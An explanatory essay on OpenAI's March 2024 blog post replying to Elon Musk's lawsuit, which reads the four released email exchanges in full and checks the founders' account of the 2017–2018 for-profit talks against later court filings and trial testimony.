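# OpenAI's March 2024 post "OpenAI and Elon Musk" and the emails it released

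## What was the post, and what was it answering?

"OpenAI and Elon Musk" is a blog post that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published on 5 March 2024. Five of its founders, Greg Brockman, Ilya Sutskever, John Schulman, Sam Altman and Wojciech Zaremba, signed the post. They were replying to Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, who had helped to found OpenAI, left it in 2018, and sued it five days earlier. They gave their account of the quarrel and released four old email exchanges, which they offered as proof that Musk had once favoured much of what he was now suing over. Musk withdrew the suit that June, in the week of a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, according to the law firm Akin's *Elon Musk Drops Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2024). He sued again in federal court in August 2024 and lost in May 2026, when a jury found that he had brought his claims too late.

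### OpenAI before the lawsuit

In his *Complaint*, Musk (2024) traced OpenAI to a May 2015 email from Altman, who then ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator. Altman doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought it would be good if someone other than Google developed it first. Google had bought DeepMind, a leading AI laboratory, the year before. Musk had tried to raise the money to buy DeepMind himself, so he needed little persuading. On 8 December 2015 the founders incorporated OpenAI, Inc. in Delaware as a nonprofit, and three days later they announced it, with Musk and Altman as co-chairs and Brockman as chief technology officer. Musk chose the name, paid the rent on the first office, and by his account made the call that persuaded Sutskever to leave Google and become chief scientist. He says he donated more than $44 million between 2016 and September 2020,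 most of it in the first two years.

Musk stepped down as co-chair in February 2018. In March 2019 OpenAI announced OpenAI LP, a for-profit subsidiary that could take money from investors but capped their returns. The nonprofit kept control through a general partner that it wholly owned. OpenAI warned investors in the term sheet that the mission came before profit and that they would be wise to think of their money as a kind of donation. Microsoft became the largest investor. In September 2020 it took an exclusive licence to GPT-3, then OpenAI's newest language model, and it later committed $10 billion.

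That licence covers only technology short of artificial general intelligence, or AGI, which OpenAI defines as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. The nonprofit's board decides when the company has reached AGI. In November 2023 the board, which included Sutskever, dismissed Altman as chief executive for not being candid with it. Four days later he was back, and most of the directors were leaving.

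### What Musk alleged

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and eight OpenAI entities, but not Microsoft, in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 February 2024. His case centred on what he called the Founding Agreement. He alleged that he, Altman and Brockman had agreed in 2015 that the laboratory would be a nonprofit developing AGI for the benefit of humanity, not shareholders, and that it would be open-source, withholding technology if safety required it but never for commercial advantage.

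Musk attached no contract with that title. He pieced the agreement together from other papers, mainly the certificate of incorporation and a June 2015 email in which Altman proposed that a foundation own the technology and use it for the good of the world. Musk had replied, "Agree on all." The certificate is the more formal of the two, but its wording is loose. It states that the corporation "will seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which would let a company keep a good deal to itself and still say it had complied. Techdirt sympathized with the idea of forcing OpenAI to open up GPT-4 but could not see how Musk would win. It cited Nilay Patel, a journalist and former lawyer, who said that a contract needs an offer, an acceptance and an exchange of value, and that one was hard to find here.

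The complaint has five causes of action:

1. Breach of contract. Musk alleged that OpenAI broke the Founding Agreement by licensing GPT-4, its 2023 model, exclusively to Microsoft; by keeping the model's design secret and charging people to use it; and by giving Microsoft a seat on the nonprofit's board. Elsewhere in the complaint he describes this as an observer's seat, which is a smaller thing.
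2. Promissory estoppel, a doctrine under which a court can enforce a promise without a full contract if someone reasonably relied on it and lost by doing so. Musk's reliance was his money and his time.
3. Breach of fiduciary duty. Under California law, he argued, those who take charitable donations must spend them on the purpose for which donors gave them.
4. Unfair business practices, on the ground that OpenAI had solicited donations under false pretences.
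5. An accounting, meaning an order that OpenAI show what it did with the money and with the inventions the money paid for.

Musk asked the court to make OpenAI keep publishing its research and to bar it from using the nonprofit's assets for the financial benefit of Altman, Brockman, Microsoft or any other particular person or company. He also sought restitution and damages, and promised to give any damages to charity.

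Musk's strangest request was that the court declare GPT-4 to be AGI. Microsoft's licence excludes AGI, and Musk argued that GPT-4 qualified, so OpenAI had no right to give it to Microsoft. He cited GPT-4's scores, which were in the 90th percentile on the bar exam and the 99th on the verbal part of a graduate admissions test. He also cited Microsoft's own researchers, who had written that GPT-4 could reasonably be viewed as an early version of an AGI system. He wanted the same ruling on Q*, a project that OpenAI was reportedly developing. He asked a court to decide because he no longer trusted OpenAI's board to do so. He alleged that Altman had picked the new directors with Microsoft's approval, and that they would have every reason never to find that OpenAI had reached AGI.

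This argument is not strong as it stands. The Microsoft researchers had called GPT-4 an "early (yet still incomplete)" version, and doing well on exams falls short of outperforming people at most economically valuable work. Mathew Ingram, in CJR's *OpenAI and Microsoft respond to the Times* (2024), noted that people inside Microsoft also disagreed about the researchers' judgment. Alex Kantrowitz, in Big Technology's *After Musk’s Lawsuit, No More Illusions About OpenAI*, thought the claim dubious but believed that Musk had identified a real bind for OpenAI, which has to be close enough to AGI to justify its secrecy but far enough from it to keep supplying Microsoft.

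Musk was also the first to give his account of 2017, the year that matters most to OpenAI's reply. He said that Brockman and others suggested that year that OpenAI become a for-profit corporation. His lawyers quoted an email in which he told them to stay a nonprofit or go and do something on their own, and said he would stop funding OpenAI until they committed themselves. According to Musk, all three then told him they would stay with the nonprofit.

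### What the founders wrote back

OpenAI had rejected the suit almost at once, as Metz (2024) reported on 1 March in *OpenAI ‘categorically disagrees’ with Elon Musk’s lawsuit against it*. Axios' *OpenAI uses Musk's emails to challenge his lawsuit* (2024) describes an internal memo, seen by reporters, in which OpenAI's strategy chief, Jason Kwon, denied that the company was a "de facto subsidiary" of Microsoft. The post of 5 March was OpenAI's first reply to include documents.

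The post opens by stating OpenAI's mission, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, and saying that the company intended to seek dismissal of all of Musk's claims (OpenAI, 2024). Three arguments follow, each under its own heading.

Under the first heading, the founders argued that AGI would need far more money than they had imagined. Altman and Brockman had planned to raise $100 million. Musk told them to announce $1 billion and offered to cover whatever others did not give. The founders released an email showing this, which Entrepreneur dated to November 2015. They said Musk gave the nonprofit less than $45 million, while other donors gave over $90 million. The figure for Musk agrees with his own. The figure for other donors casts doubt on his claim in the complaint that he supplied a majority of the funding in the first several years. Both can be true if most of the other donors' money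 came later, but the founders gave no dates or accounts. They also released nothing to support their next claim, that in early 2017 they began to estimate how much computing power AGI would take and saw that they would need billions of dollars a year.

The post's main claim is in its second heading: "We and Elon recognized a for-profit entity would be necessary" to raise that kind of money. According to the founders, they and Musk decided in late 2017 to create a for-profit company. Musk wanted majority equity, initial control of the board, and to be chief executive. He withheld his funding while they argued, and the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries and running costs. The founders turned Musk down because they thought it wrong for any one person to have absolute control over OpenAI. The post quotes no document for any part of this account.

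The next email in the post is from February 2018. In it, Musk forwarded a proposal that OpenAI attach itself to Tesla and added that he agreed. He left soon afterwards. The founders recalled that he put OpenAI's chance of success at zero, planned to build a competitor inside Tesla, and wished them well in finding their own way to raise billions, but they again cited no email for what he said on leaving. They did cite one from December 2018, ten months after he left, in which he told them that even several hundred million dollars would not be enough.

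The four exchanges date from November 2015, January 2016, February 2018 and December 2018. The founders released nothing from 2017, the year in which, by their own account, Musk agreed to a for-profit company and tried to take control of it. His lawyers had quoted an email from that year only days before. The omission may be innocent, since companies at the start of a lawsuit are often careful about what they release. OpenAI did publish a second batch in December 2024, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects both. But in March 2024, an outsider who wanted to know what had happened in 2017 had only one quoted email from Musk's side and an unsupported account from OpenAI's.

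The third argument is about what "open" means. OpenAI described its mission as making useful tools widely available, and gave examples. Hundreds of millions of people used the free version of its AI. Albania was using OpenAI's tools to speed up its entry into the European Union by as much as five and a half years. Digital Green, which works with farmers in Kenya and India, had cut the cost of agricultural advice a hundredfold. Lifespan, a healthcare provider in Rhode Island, had used GPT-4 to rewrite surgical consent forms from a college reading level to that of an eleven- or twelve-year-old. Iceland was using GPT-4 to help preserve Icelandic. The founders gave no sources for these figures. Even if the figures are all right, they don't address Musk's complaint, which was about secrecy, because a farmer can get good advice from GPT-4 without anyone outside the company knowing how it works.

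The founders defended OpenAI's secrecy with the last of the emails they released. In January 2016, Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI and that it did not have to share its science, and Musk replied "Yup".

The tone is hurt and familiar. The founders call Musk "Elon" and end by saying how sad they are that someone they had admired "told us we would fail, started a competitor, and then sued us". The post makes no legal argument and doesn't mention Microsoft or the question of whether GPT-4 is AGI. On 11 March the founders added a line saying that they wanted the court to assign the case to dedicated management, since it involved AI and events spread over almost a decade. The company's lawyers were blunter than the founders, calling the suit "frivolous" and "incoherent" in a court filing that Fortune (2024) reported the next day.

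Sutskever, to whom Musk had written "Yup", was one of the signatories, and his signature attracted notice of its own. He had voted to remove Altman in November and then changed his mind, and OpenAI had not explained what his job now was. *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024) described the post as his return to public view.

### First reactions

Musk replied on X on Wednesday 6 March. "Change your name to ClosedAI and I will drop the lawsuit," he wrote under OpenAI's announcement of the post, according to DT Next's *Musk says will drop lawsuit if OpenAI changes name to ClosedAI*. Griffin (2024), in *OpenAI fight spills out into public*, also dated the jokes to that Wednesday. Musk added that OpenAI needed to stop living a lie. He also posted a doctored photograph of Altman wearing a visitor's badge with the name "ClosedAI" on it, NDTV reported.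 He did not dispute the emails in any of these replies.

Most reporters largely accepted OpenAI's reading of the emails. Metz and Ghaffary wrote that Musk's own messages showed him backing the plan for a for-profit business, as did Reuters in a report that the South China Morning Post carried. This slightly overstates what the documents show. The Tesla email shows that Musk favoured tying OpenAI to a for-profit company in 2018, but for his consent in 2017 to a for-profit OpenAI, the post offered only the founders' recollection. VentureBeat was more careful, noting that the emails were heavily redacted and that they seemed to show Musk not pushing back on the idea, which is a weaker claim than saying he agreed to it.

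In *OpenAI continues to litigate in court of public opinion* (2024), a law blogger at ChatGPT Is Eating the World noted that OpenAI had responded to Musk's lawsuit with a blog post before answering in court, as it had with the *New York Times*'s copyright suit. The blogger thought Musk's "Yup" email was perhaps the closest thing to a smoking gun. Musk's ClosedAI joke also made the blogger wonder how serious he was about his lawsuit.

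Kantrowitz agreed that Musk's "Yup" complicated his case, but in Big Technology he was harder on OpenAI. Sutskever had added that sharing everything was the right strategy for the time being because it helped with recruitment, but the founders cut this from the quotation in the body of their post. Kantrowitz took the remark to mean that the company's early openness had mostly been a way to attract staff, which was hard to reconcile with what the founders had written in the certificate of incorporation.

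## What do the four email exchanges say when read in full?

The founders quoted a few phrases from each exchange in the body of the post and attached the emails, with names and some passages blacked out. On 6 March, a GitHub user, sdan (2024), copied the attachments, and the copy shows what readers could see at the time. Some of what the founders had withheld came out later, in court filings collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* and in a second post that OpenAI (2024) published that December.

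### The billion dollars, 22 November 2015

Less than three weeks before OpenAI launched, Brockman sent Musk a draft of the announcement and a template for job offers. Musk replied within two hours. He wanted the announcement to focus less on Y Combinator and appeal more to ordinary people, because he saw value in "having the public root for us". He thought $100 million would sound hopeless "relative to what Google or Facebook are spending", so he wanted to say $1 billion and promised to make up any shortfall.

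The founders used ellipses to cut the comparison with Google and Facebook and the sentence "This is real." The second cut is odd because those words help OpenAI. They make clear that Musk is vouching for the money, when he could otherwise be giving publicity advice about which number to print. The email has no bearing on whether OpenAI should make a profit. Two days earlier Musk had told Altman that a standard corporation with a parallel nonprofit would probably be better, but OpenAI held that email back until December 2024.

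According to the post, Musk gave less than $45 million and others gave more than $90 million. Musk's share was therefore a little under a third of the total, which was about $135 million, or $865 million short of the announced $1 billion. Taken literally, his promise to cover whatever others didn't give meant that he owed about $910 million, and he paid about 5% of that.

This is a harsh way to count. In the launch announcement, OpenAI attributed the $1 billion to a group of nine backers, including Hoffman, Peter Thiel and Amazon Web Services, and said it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of the money in the next few years. Musk had set no date for paying. In February 2016, Altman wrote to Musk asking for $20 million a year for three years to meet OpenAI's needs, according to The Tech Emails Files, an online collection of trial exhibits. Still, Musk conceded at the 2026 trial that he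 had spoken of committing up to a billion dollars. *I did say that i would commit up to a billion dollars* (2026) reports that he said he gave less because he had lost faith.

Musk's figure for how much he gave OpenAI has changed several times. The Tribune reported that in 2023 he claimed to have given $100 million, then told CNBC it was more like $50 million, while TechCrunch could trace only about $15 million to him in official filings. The figure in the complaint was just over $44 million. According to Ruwitch (2026), he accepted $38 million on the witness stand, but told the court that his money and intangible contributions, such as his reputation, were worth over $100 million.

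Rent may explain the gap between $38 million and $45 million. Musk testified that he gave $5 million a quarter and paid $3 million a year for OpenAI's main office, according to The Verge's *After I received these reassurances* (2026). He made his last quarterly gift in May 2017 but kept paying rent until 2020. According to Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026), OpenAI's figure of $38 million covers only the time before he left the board in February 2018. Another two and a half years of rent would bring the total to about $45 million. But Musk seems to have described $38 million as the sum of his donations and rent payments, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. How much of the rent was a gift is also debatable. Musk held the lease himself, and his company Neuralink also used the building, a point OpenAI's lawyer pressed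 in an exchange TechRadar described.

Musk's claim to have supplied most of the early money is better supported than the post's totals suggest. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) includes Brockman's notes of a late 2017 conversation in which Musk complained that he hadn't expected to be "70% of the cash contributions". If he had given about $35 million by then, the other donors had given about $15 million, and most of their $90 million arrived later.

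### "Yup", 2 January 2016

The second exchange began with an email to Musk from someone whose name OpenAI blacked out. The sender congratulated him on landing a Falcon 9 rocket, then told him that open-sourcing AI would not magically solve the safety problem and might make things more dangerous. The sender linked to *Should AI Be Open?*, a 2015 essay by Scott Alexander on his blog Slate Star Codex, and asked for Musk's counter-arguments. Musk forwarded the email to Altman, Sutskever and Brockman six minutes later.

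Alexander had written the essay within a week of OpenAI's launch. He was responding partly to an interview in which Altman had promised that "anything the group develops will be available to everyone." Alexander imagined two researchers, Dr. Good, who tests an AI for as long as it takes to be confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who just wants to finish first. His argument goes roughly like this:

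1. It is quicker to build an AI without worrying about how it will behave than to spend years testing it. In a fair race, Dr. Amoral wins.
2. The race might not be fair, because the best researchers might all see the danger and join Dr. Good. Then Dr. Good's team would know things that Dr. Amoral doesn't.
3. If Dr. Good's team publishes what it knows, it loses that advantage. Dr. Amoral can download the work and switch it on while Dr. Good is still testing.
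4. This would be fatal in a hard takeoff, in which an AI goes from modest to overwhelming ability very quickly. Alexander's example is an AI that is as smart as a cow on 1 January and is building a ring around the sun by 1 February. Nobody would have time to correct a mistake, and giving everyone else an AI of their own wouldn't help.

Alexander granted that openness makes sense if progress is slow and AIs are easy to control, since the main worry then is that one company ends up with all the power. He didn't think that worry justified the risk.

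Sutskever replied to the group in under an hour. He summarized the argument in one sentence without disputing it, adding that the unscrupulous person would need an overwhelming amount of hardware. This led to the advice that the founders later quoted, about becoming less open and not having to share the science. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed. He still favoured sharing everything in the short and possibly medium term, to help with recruitment. Musk replied "Yup" five minutes later.

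Sutskever's policy doesn't fully answer Alexander's objection. If a hard takeoff is possible, a laboratory may not know how close the takeoff is, and by the time it decides to stop publishing, Dr. Amoral may already have what he needs.

The founders cut both the remark about recruitment and the sentence about a hard takeoff that Sutskever had begun with. The second cut matters more because it removes his reason for secrecy. Someone who read only the body of the post would learn that Musk had agreed to secrecy, but not that Sutskever had been talking about safety. The founders weren't exactly hiding this, since the attached email contained both passages. Willison (2024), a software developer, quoted them on his blog the next day.

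Musk's "Yup" is good evidence that he never expected OpenAI to publish everything forever, but weak evidence that he would have accepted keeping GPT-4's design secret in order to sell access to it. Sutskever's argument about hard takeoff fits within the safety exception in Musk's version of the Founding Agreement. Sutskever's remark about not sharing the science isn't limited to safety, and Musk didn't object to it. But Musk answered the whole paragraph with one word, and it's hard to know how closely he had read it.

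OpenAI had better evidence than this. In a June 2015 email to Musk, Altman had proposed "an ongoing conversation about what work should be open-sourced and what shouldn't". Musk replied "Agree on all", and later relied on the same email for his Founding Agreement. In November 2015 Altman told him that the bylaws would require the board's consent before OpenAI released any technology that might endanger humanity.

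In March 2016, a fact-checker from Wired asked Brockman whether OpenAI was giving away all of its research. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reproduces the draft answer he sent Musk. Brockman wrote that giving research away was the best approach in the short term, but that later it might be better "not to immediately share a potentially dangerous technology". He added that OpenAI would always give away the benefits of its research. Musk replied, "Sounds good". This is stronger evidence of agreement than "Yup", because Musk was approving words meant for a magazine, and Brockman had spelled out when OpenAI might hold something back. But the exchange is also more clearly about danger, so it is weak evidence that Musk accepted secrecy for business reasons.

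Brockman didn't mention recruitment to Wired. He defended spreading AI widely, arguing that many AIs of similar ability could keep one bad actor in check, but added that he wouldn't claim to have all the answers. Alexander had argued that such checks would fail in a hard takeoff.

OpenAI's public language in December 2015 suggested more openness than any of these private messages. Musk's draft of the announcement described a plan to "disseminate AI technology as broadly as possible", and the published version said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as possible". Neither phrase is strictly a promise to publish code, but Altman came much closer to making one in his interview. The certificate of incorporation, with the qualifier "when applicable", was closer to what the founders were telling each other. A researcher or donor who had read only the interview would have had good reason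 to expect more openness than the founders intended.

### Karpathy's Tesla proposal, 1 February 2018

In March 2024, Entrepreneur attributed the "cash cow" email to an "unnamed third party". The writer was Andrej Karpathy, an early OpenAI researcher whom Musk had hired away to run Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system.

On 31 January 2018 Karpathy sent Musk figures on the papers submitted to a leading AI conference, with 83 from Google and 20 or 30 from each of the top universities. Musk forwarded them to the founders with a warning that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". He asked Karpathy what they should do, and Karpathy answered just before midnight.

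His reasoning started with DeepMind's spending, which was about $250 million in 2016, not counting computing power, and which he guessed had since risen to around half a billion a year. Google's parent company, Alphabet, could easily afford this out of yearly profits of about $20 billion. OpenAI blacked out these figures in March 2024. Google also had several other AI groups, its own chips, and about a third of all research in the field.

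Karpathy suspected that computing power was necessary for AGI and might even be sufficient. He wrote that the core algorithms had hardly changed since the 1990s and that progress came mostly from computers, data and infrastructure. A new algorithm gave little advantage, he argued, because rivals could copy it almost immediately once its inventors published it, and it wouldn't do much without scale. He also wrote that OpenAI was "burning cash", had no way of raising enough to compete, and might even be helping Google for free by publishing its work.

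He then considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit company. He thought this would probably attract a lot of investment, but OpenAI would have to build a product from scratch, which would take a long time and distract it from research. It might never catch up with Google, and its investors might push it in the wrong direction.

Karpathy preferred to attach OpenAI to Tesla, which already had products to sell. He thought Apple and Amazon had the wrong culture. In his analogy, Tesla had already built the first stage of a rocket, with its supply chain and with cars that carried a computer and an internet connection. The second stage would be full self-driving, which OpenAI could help speed up. If that worked in two or three years, Tesla would sell many more cars and trucks. Its market value would rise, to what his shorthand seems to put at hundreds of billions of dollars, and the revenue would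 pay for AI research. He could see no other way to reach "sustainable Google-scale capital within a decade".

Musk forwarded this to Sutskever and Brockman a few hours later, at 3:52 a.m., commenting that Karpathy was "exactly right". The founders quoted most of his note, replacing only "We may wish it otherwise, but, in my and Andrej's opinion" with an ellipsis. The omission makes Musk sound a little more certain and less regretful than he was.

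The more important omission is that Karpathy's email considered a for-profit OpenAI and advised against it. The founders used the email under a heading about how they and Musk had recognized that a for-profit entity would be necessary, but Musk had called Karpathy's email exactly right. So the exchange isn't evidence of any agreement that OpenAI should become a for-profit company. If anything, it is slight evidence against one, at least by February 2018.

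Neither Musk nor Karpathy objected to profit on principle, so this exchange doesn't make Musk look like a defender of the nonprofit either. They doubted that a for-profit OpenAI could make enough money soon enough, and they wanted it to rely on Tesla, which Musk ran. Brockman and Sutskever had told Musk in September 2017 that Tesla's duty to its shareholders did not fit OpenAI's mission. Karpathy did not explain what "attach" would mean legally. The founders took it to mean a merger, and OpenAI added in its December 2024 post that Musk had offered an immediate budget of a billion dollars, but that the staff did not want to work at Tesla.

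The founders also overlooked the part of the email most useful to their argument about openness. Karpathy's point about helping Google for free is a competitive reason to publish less, unrelated to dangerous technology, and it is much closer than Sutskever's reason to the kind of secrecy Musk was suing over. Karpathy didn't recommend secrecy, and Musk may only have been endorsing the conclusion about Tesla, but his "exactly right" should count as consent to Karpathy's point if his "Yup" counts as consent to Sutskever's.

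The email was a poor forecast. Within five years, Microsoft had committed $10 billion to OpenAI through the for-profit route that Karpathy had doubted.

### The zero, 26 December 2018

Musk had left OpenAI ten months before the last email. On 17 December 2018 Altman sent him a friendly update about video games, robot hands and progress on language. He mentioned a deal to move OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft and said OpenAI had enough money for about two years. Musk replied that it sounded good and suggested meeting. Nine days later he sent the last email, with the subject line "I feel I should reiterate", to Sutskever and Brockman and copied Altman.

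The founders quoted both Musk's line about several hundred million dollars and his next sentence, that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it". Just before these lines, he had put OpenAI's chance of mattering next to DeepMind and Google at 0% "without a dramatic change in execution and resources". "Not 1%," he added. He then lamented that humanity's future was in the hands of a person whose name OpenAI blacked out. The exhibit listed by The Tech Emails Files gives the name as "Demis", meaning Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind. Musk also compared OpenAI to Blue Origin, Jeff Bezos's rocket company, which he considered hopelessly behind SpaceX, and ended by saying he hoped he was wrong. OpenAI blacked out the Blue Origin comparison in March 2024 and restored it in December.

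Musk thought OpenAI would be irrelevant if it carried on as it was, and he was talking about whether it could compete with Google, which is not quite the same as whether it could do any good. In the email, he asked for billions without saying whether they should come from donors, investors or Tesla, and without mentioning any change in OpenAI's corporate form. OpenAI can reasonably reply that nobody donates billions of dollars a year to a laboratory. Musk seems to have thought so himself, since he said in late 2017, according to Brockman's notes, that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the sum required, but that is an inference from another conversation.

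The founders recall that Musk gave them no chance when he left in February 2018, but no email from that month supports this. At the trial, Brockman testified that Musk had told him on leaving that there was "no hope — zero percent chance" (Lopatto and Lawler, 2026). Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist, had a milder recollection, of a tense meeting that February with 50 to 60 employees (The American Bazaar, 2026). Musk said there that he had a conflict of interest because Tesla would be recruiting from the same pool of researchers, and he showed a general lack of confidence in OpenAI's path (Field, 2026).

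Both witnesses worked for OpenAI, and Brockman was a defendant, so their testimony alone wouldn't settle much. But they may be describing different conversations, and the emails from the time make Brockman's version believable. Three weeks before he left, Musk wrote of "certain failure." The day after writing that, he called Tesla the only path with any hope and said its chances were small but not zero, which suggests he saw little chance for OpenAI on its own.

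The founders probably had the substance right, but they left out Musk's condition. OpenAI included it in January 2026, when it wrote that Musk gave the company no chance of success unless it raised billions of dollars.

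## Do later records support the post's account of 2017 and 2018?

Nobody outside the dispute could check the founders' account of 2017 until November 2024, when Musk's side filed a batch of emails in the federal suit. OpenAI released more that December and some private notes in January 2026, and the main participants testified that spring. According to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), the jury decided the case on the filing deadline after two hours, without choosing between their accounts. The best guide to 2017 is still what people wrote at the time, though each side chose what to publish.

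### The price of AGI

The founders wrote that in early 2017 they realized AGI would take billions of dollars a year. They had certainly changed their minds about computing power. In February 2016 Sutskever told Musk that they couldn't build AI yet because they lacked key ideas, and that massive computer clusters mattered less. On 12 June 2017 he told Musk that the smallest competitive cluster was now 10 to 100 times larger, because researchers had learned to spread a single experiment over hundreds of chips. Musk answered the next morning that they should find the least expensive way to make sure computing power was not a constraint.

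Sutskever estimated hardware costs in an email on 12 July, which OpenAI published in December 2024. He wanted to go from 600 GPUs (the graphics chips that researchers use to train AI) to 5,000 as soon as possible. He expected this to cost at most $12 million in hardware and $5–6 million in running costs over the next year. Hardware spending would then have to grow exponentially, but he thought AGI could "ultimately be built with less than $10B in hardware".

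That is $10 billion in total, while the founders' later figure was billions every year. The two figures are closer than they look, because most exponential spending comes near the end. If spending doubled every year until the total reached $10 billion, the last year alone would account for about $5 billion. But in notes from November 2017, which OpenAI released in 2026, Brockman estimated that OpenAI would need at most $150 million for 2018. In the released emails, Musk is the first to write of billions per year, in December 2018.

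The founders were right that donations would fall short. In September 2017, Shivon Zilis, the go-between for Musk and OpenAI, told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever believed a determined effort could bring in hundreds of millions, while Altman was confident only of tens of millions. Altman's estimate was closer. OpenAI set out to raise $100 million in 2018 and got just under $50 million, according to The Verge's *Musk suspended his quarterly donations in 2017* (2026).

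Later records also support the post's donation totals. When OpenAI asked the judge to decide the case without a trial, it cited tax filings that show about $133.2 million in contributions from 2016 to 2020 (OpenAI, 2025). If Musk gave $38 million of that, other donors gave about $95 million, which is consistent with the post's figure of "more than $90M".

### The agreement on a for-profit

In the March 2024 post, the founders dated the decision to create a for-profit to late 2017, but the talks had collapsed by then. OpenAI changed the date to summer 2017 in its December 2024 post, and the records support the earlier date.

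On 13 July Brockman met Musk and discussed several things, including a merger with Cerebras, a chip start-up. He texted Zilis that evening that Musk had called the nonprofit "def the right one early on, may not be the right one now", and that he and Sutskever agreed with him. This is only Brockman's report of what Musk said, but he sent it to Musk's go-between within hours of the meeting, years before anyone sued, and she could easily have checked it.

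Eight days later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a plan in three stages: a research nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit doing research and hardware from 2018, and at some point a government project. Musk didn't object, and said he had a tentative game plan too. On 11 August OpenAI's bot beat the best human players at one-on-one Dota 2, a video game, and Musk wrote: "Time to make the next step for OpenAI. This is the triggering event." He didn't say what the step was, but after the July exchange it's hard to think what else he could have meant but the move to a for-profit.

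His enthusiasm wavered. On 28 August Zilis sent him seven questions that Brockman and Sutskever still had about control, equity and his time. He answered seven minutes later: "Please encourage them to go start a company. I've had enough." OpenAI left this out of its December post.

Musk returned to the discussions within weeks. According to notes of a September call, he wondered how to move from a nonprofit to "something which is essentially philanthropic endeavor and is B-corp or C-corp". A C-corp is an ordinary company. By B-corp the founders meant a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also names a public purpose. Musk said he would sort out the B-corp the next day and wanted it done as quickly as possible. On 15 September his wealth manager, Jared Birchall, registered a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc. The registration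 is the strongest evidence because it doesn't depend on anyone's notes or memory.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers wrote in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* that Musk insisted throughout that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". This wasn't a finding that Musk had opposed a for-profit, because a judge deciding a summary judgment motion must read the evidence in favour of the party opposing it. Musk's lawyers had quoted the same phrase without the part about B-corps and C-corps.

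OpenAI also overstated its case in January 2026, when it argued that Musk had agreed to "the exact structure OpenAI has today", a nonprofit alongside a for-profit. Musk said on the call that the nonprofit "should still exist in some form", but he didn't say that it would control the company or own any of it.

Musk testified that he knew about the early for-profit talks but that Altman reassured him OpenAI would stay a nonprofit (Reuters, *Musk testifies he did not read 'fine print' about OpenAI*, 2026). Both statements can be true, because the reassurance came after the talks had failed.

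### Musk's terms

To show that Musk wanted majority equity, OpenAI published text messages that Brockman and Zilis exchanged on 4 September. One of the two wrote that Musk "sounded fairly non-negotiable on his equity being between 50-60".

It matters whether Brockman or Zilis wrote the line, because Brockman is now a defendant and Zilis worked for Musk. OpenAI attributes it to Zilis, but a widely read transcription of the emails attributes it to Brockman. Zilis is the likelier author. Earlier in the conversation, the same person refers to "your overrule provision". A week before, Zilis had told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever were wondering about such a provision, so "your" makes sense if she was writing to Brockman. In any case, Musk testified that he had initially sought a majority stake, according to PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings*.

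Musk set out his board plan in an email to Sutskever just after midnight on 13 September. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats, elected by the ordinary shareholders. The first investors, mostly Musk himself, would appoint four. He expected the board to grow to 12 and probably to 16 if it "really ends up deciding the fate of the world". His share of the votes would fall as it grew:

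| Size of board | Musk's seats | His share |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 4 | 57% |
| 8 | 4 | 50% |
| 9 | 4 | 44% |
| 12 | 4 | 33% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% |

Musk called 25% his minimum comfort level. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". Two new directors would have put him in the minority, but nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed. On a board of seven, any two directors could therefore keep a newcomer out. Musk would have appointed four, so he could have kept his majority for as long as he liked. The rule also protected the other founders, and nothing in the email suggests that he meant to abuse it.

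Both sides argued about this at the trial. Bloomberg's *Musk Recounts Losing Trust in Motives of OpenAI's Other Leaders* quotes Musk's testimony that control at the start seemed reasonable for someone who was putting up nearly all the money. He also told jurors that his stake would have shrunk quickly as investors came in. According to Bloomberg, Altman testified that Musk wouldn't sign a contract to give up control, and that when Musk's co-founders asked what would happen if he died, Musk said something like "maybe I should pass it to my children". According to Quartz (2026), Altman said Musk had offered only a vague promise to let his share shrink.

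No released document shows Musk refusing to sign anything, so that claim rests on Altman's word. But the worry about control predates the trial. In Zilis's list of 28 August, Brockman and Sutskever's one non-negotiable demand was an "ironclad" agreement that no single person would have absolute control of AGI. They seemed willing to let Musk have near full control for two or three years if he put in five to ten hours a week and they had a guarantee that his control would end.

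In the March 2024 post, the founders were fairly careful to write that Musk wanted "initial board control". The December 2024 timeline instead uses "absolute control", which they feared his terms would lead to but which he had not asked for.

### "Honest Thoughts"

The talks ended on 20 September. At 2:08 that afternoon, Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a long email titled "Honest Thoughts", signed by him and Brockman. They wrote that they had been about to make a final commitment the day before when they realized they had made a mistake.

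They mainly feared that the proposed structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said that he didn't want this, but also that he needed to be chief executive so that everyone would know who was in charge, even though he hated the job. OpenAI's purpose was to avoid an "AGI dictatorship". Musk feared that Demis Hassabis of DeepMind would create one, and they thought it made no sense to respond by creating a company in which Musk could become a dictator if he chose.

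This strongly supports the founders' claim that they objected to any one person having absolute control. It also makes their conduct look less principled than the post does. They admitted that they hadn't pressed Musk on control because they had let the thought of making money in two or three years drive their decisions. They had been ready to sweep the question "under the rug while Sam stood his ground".

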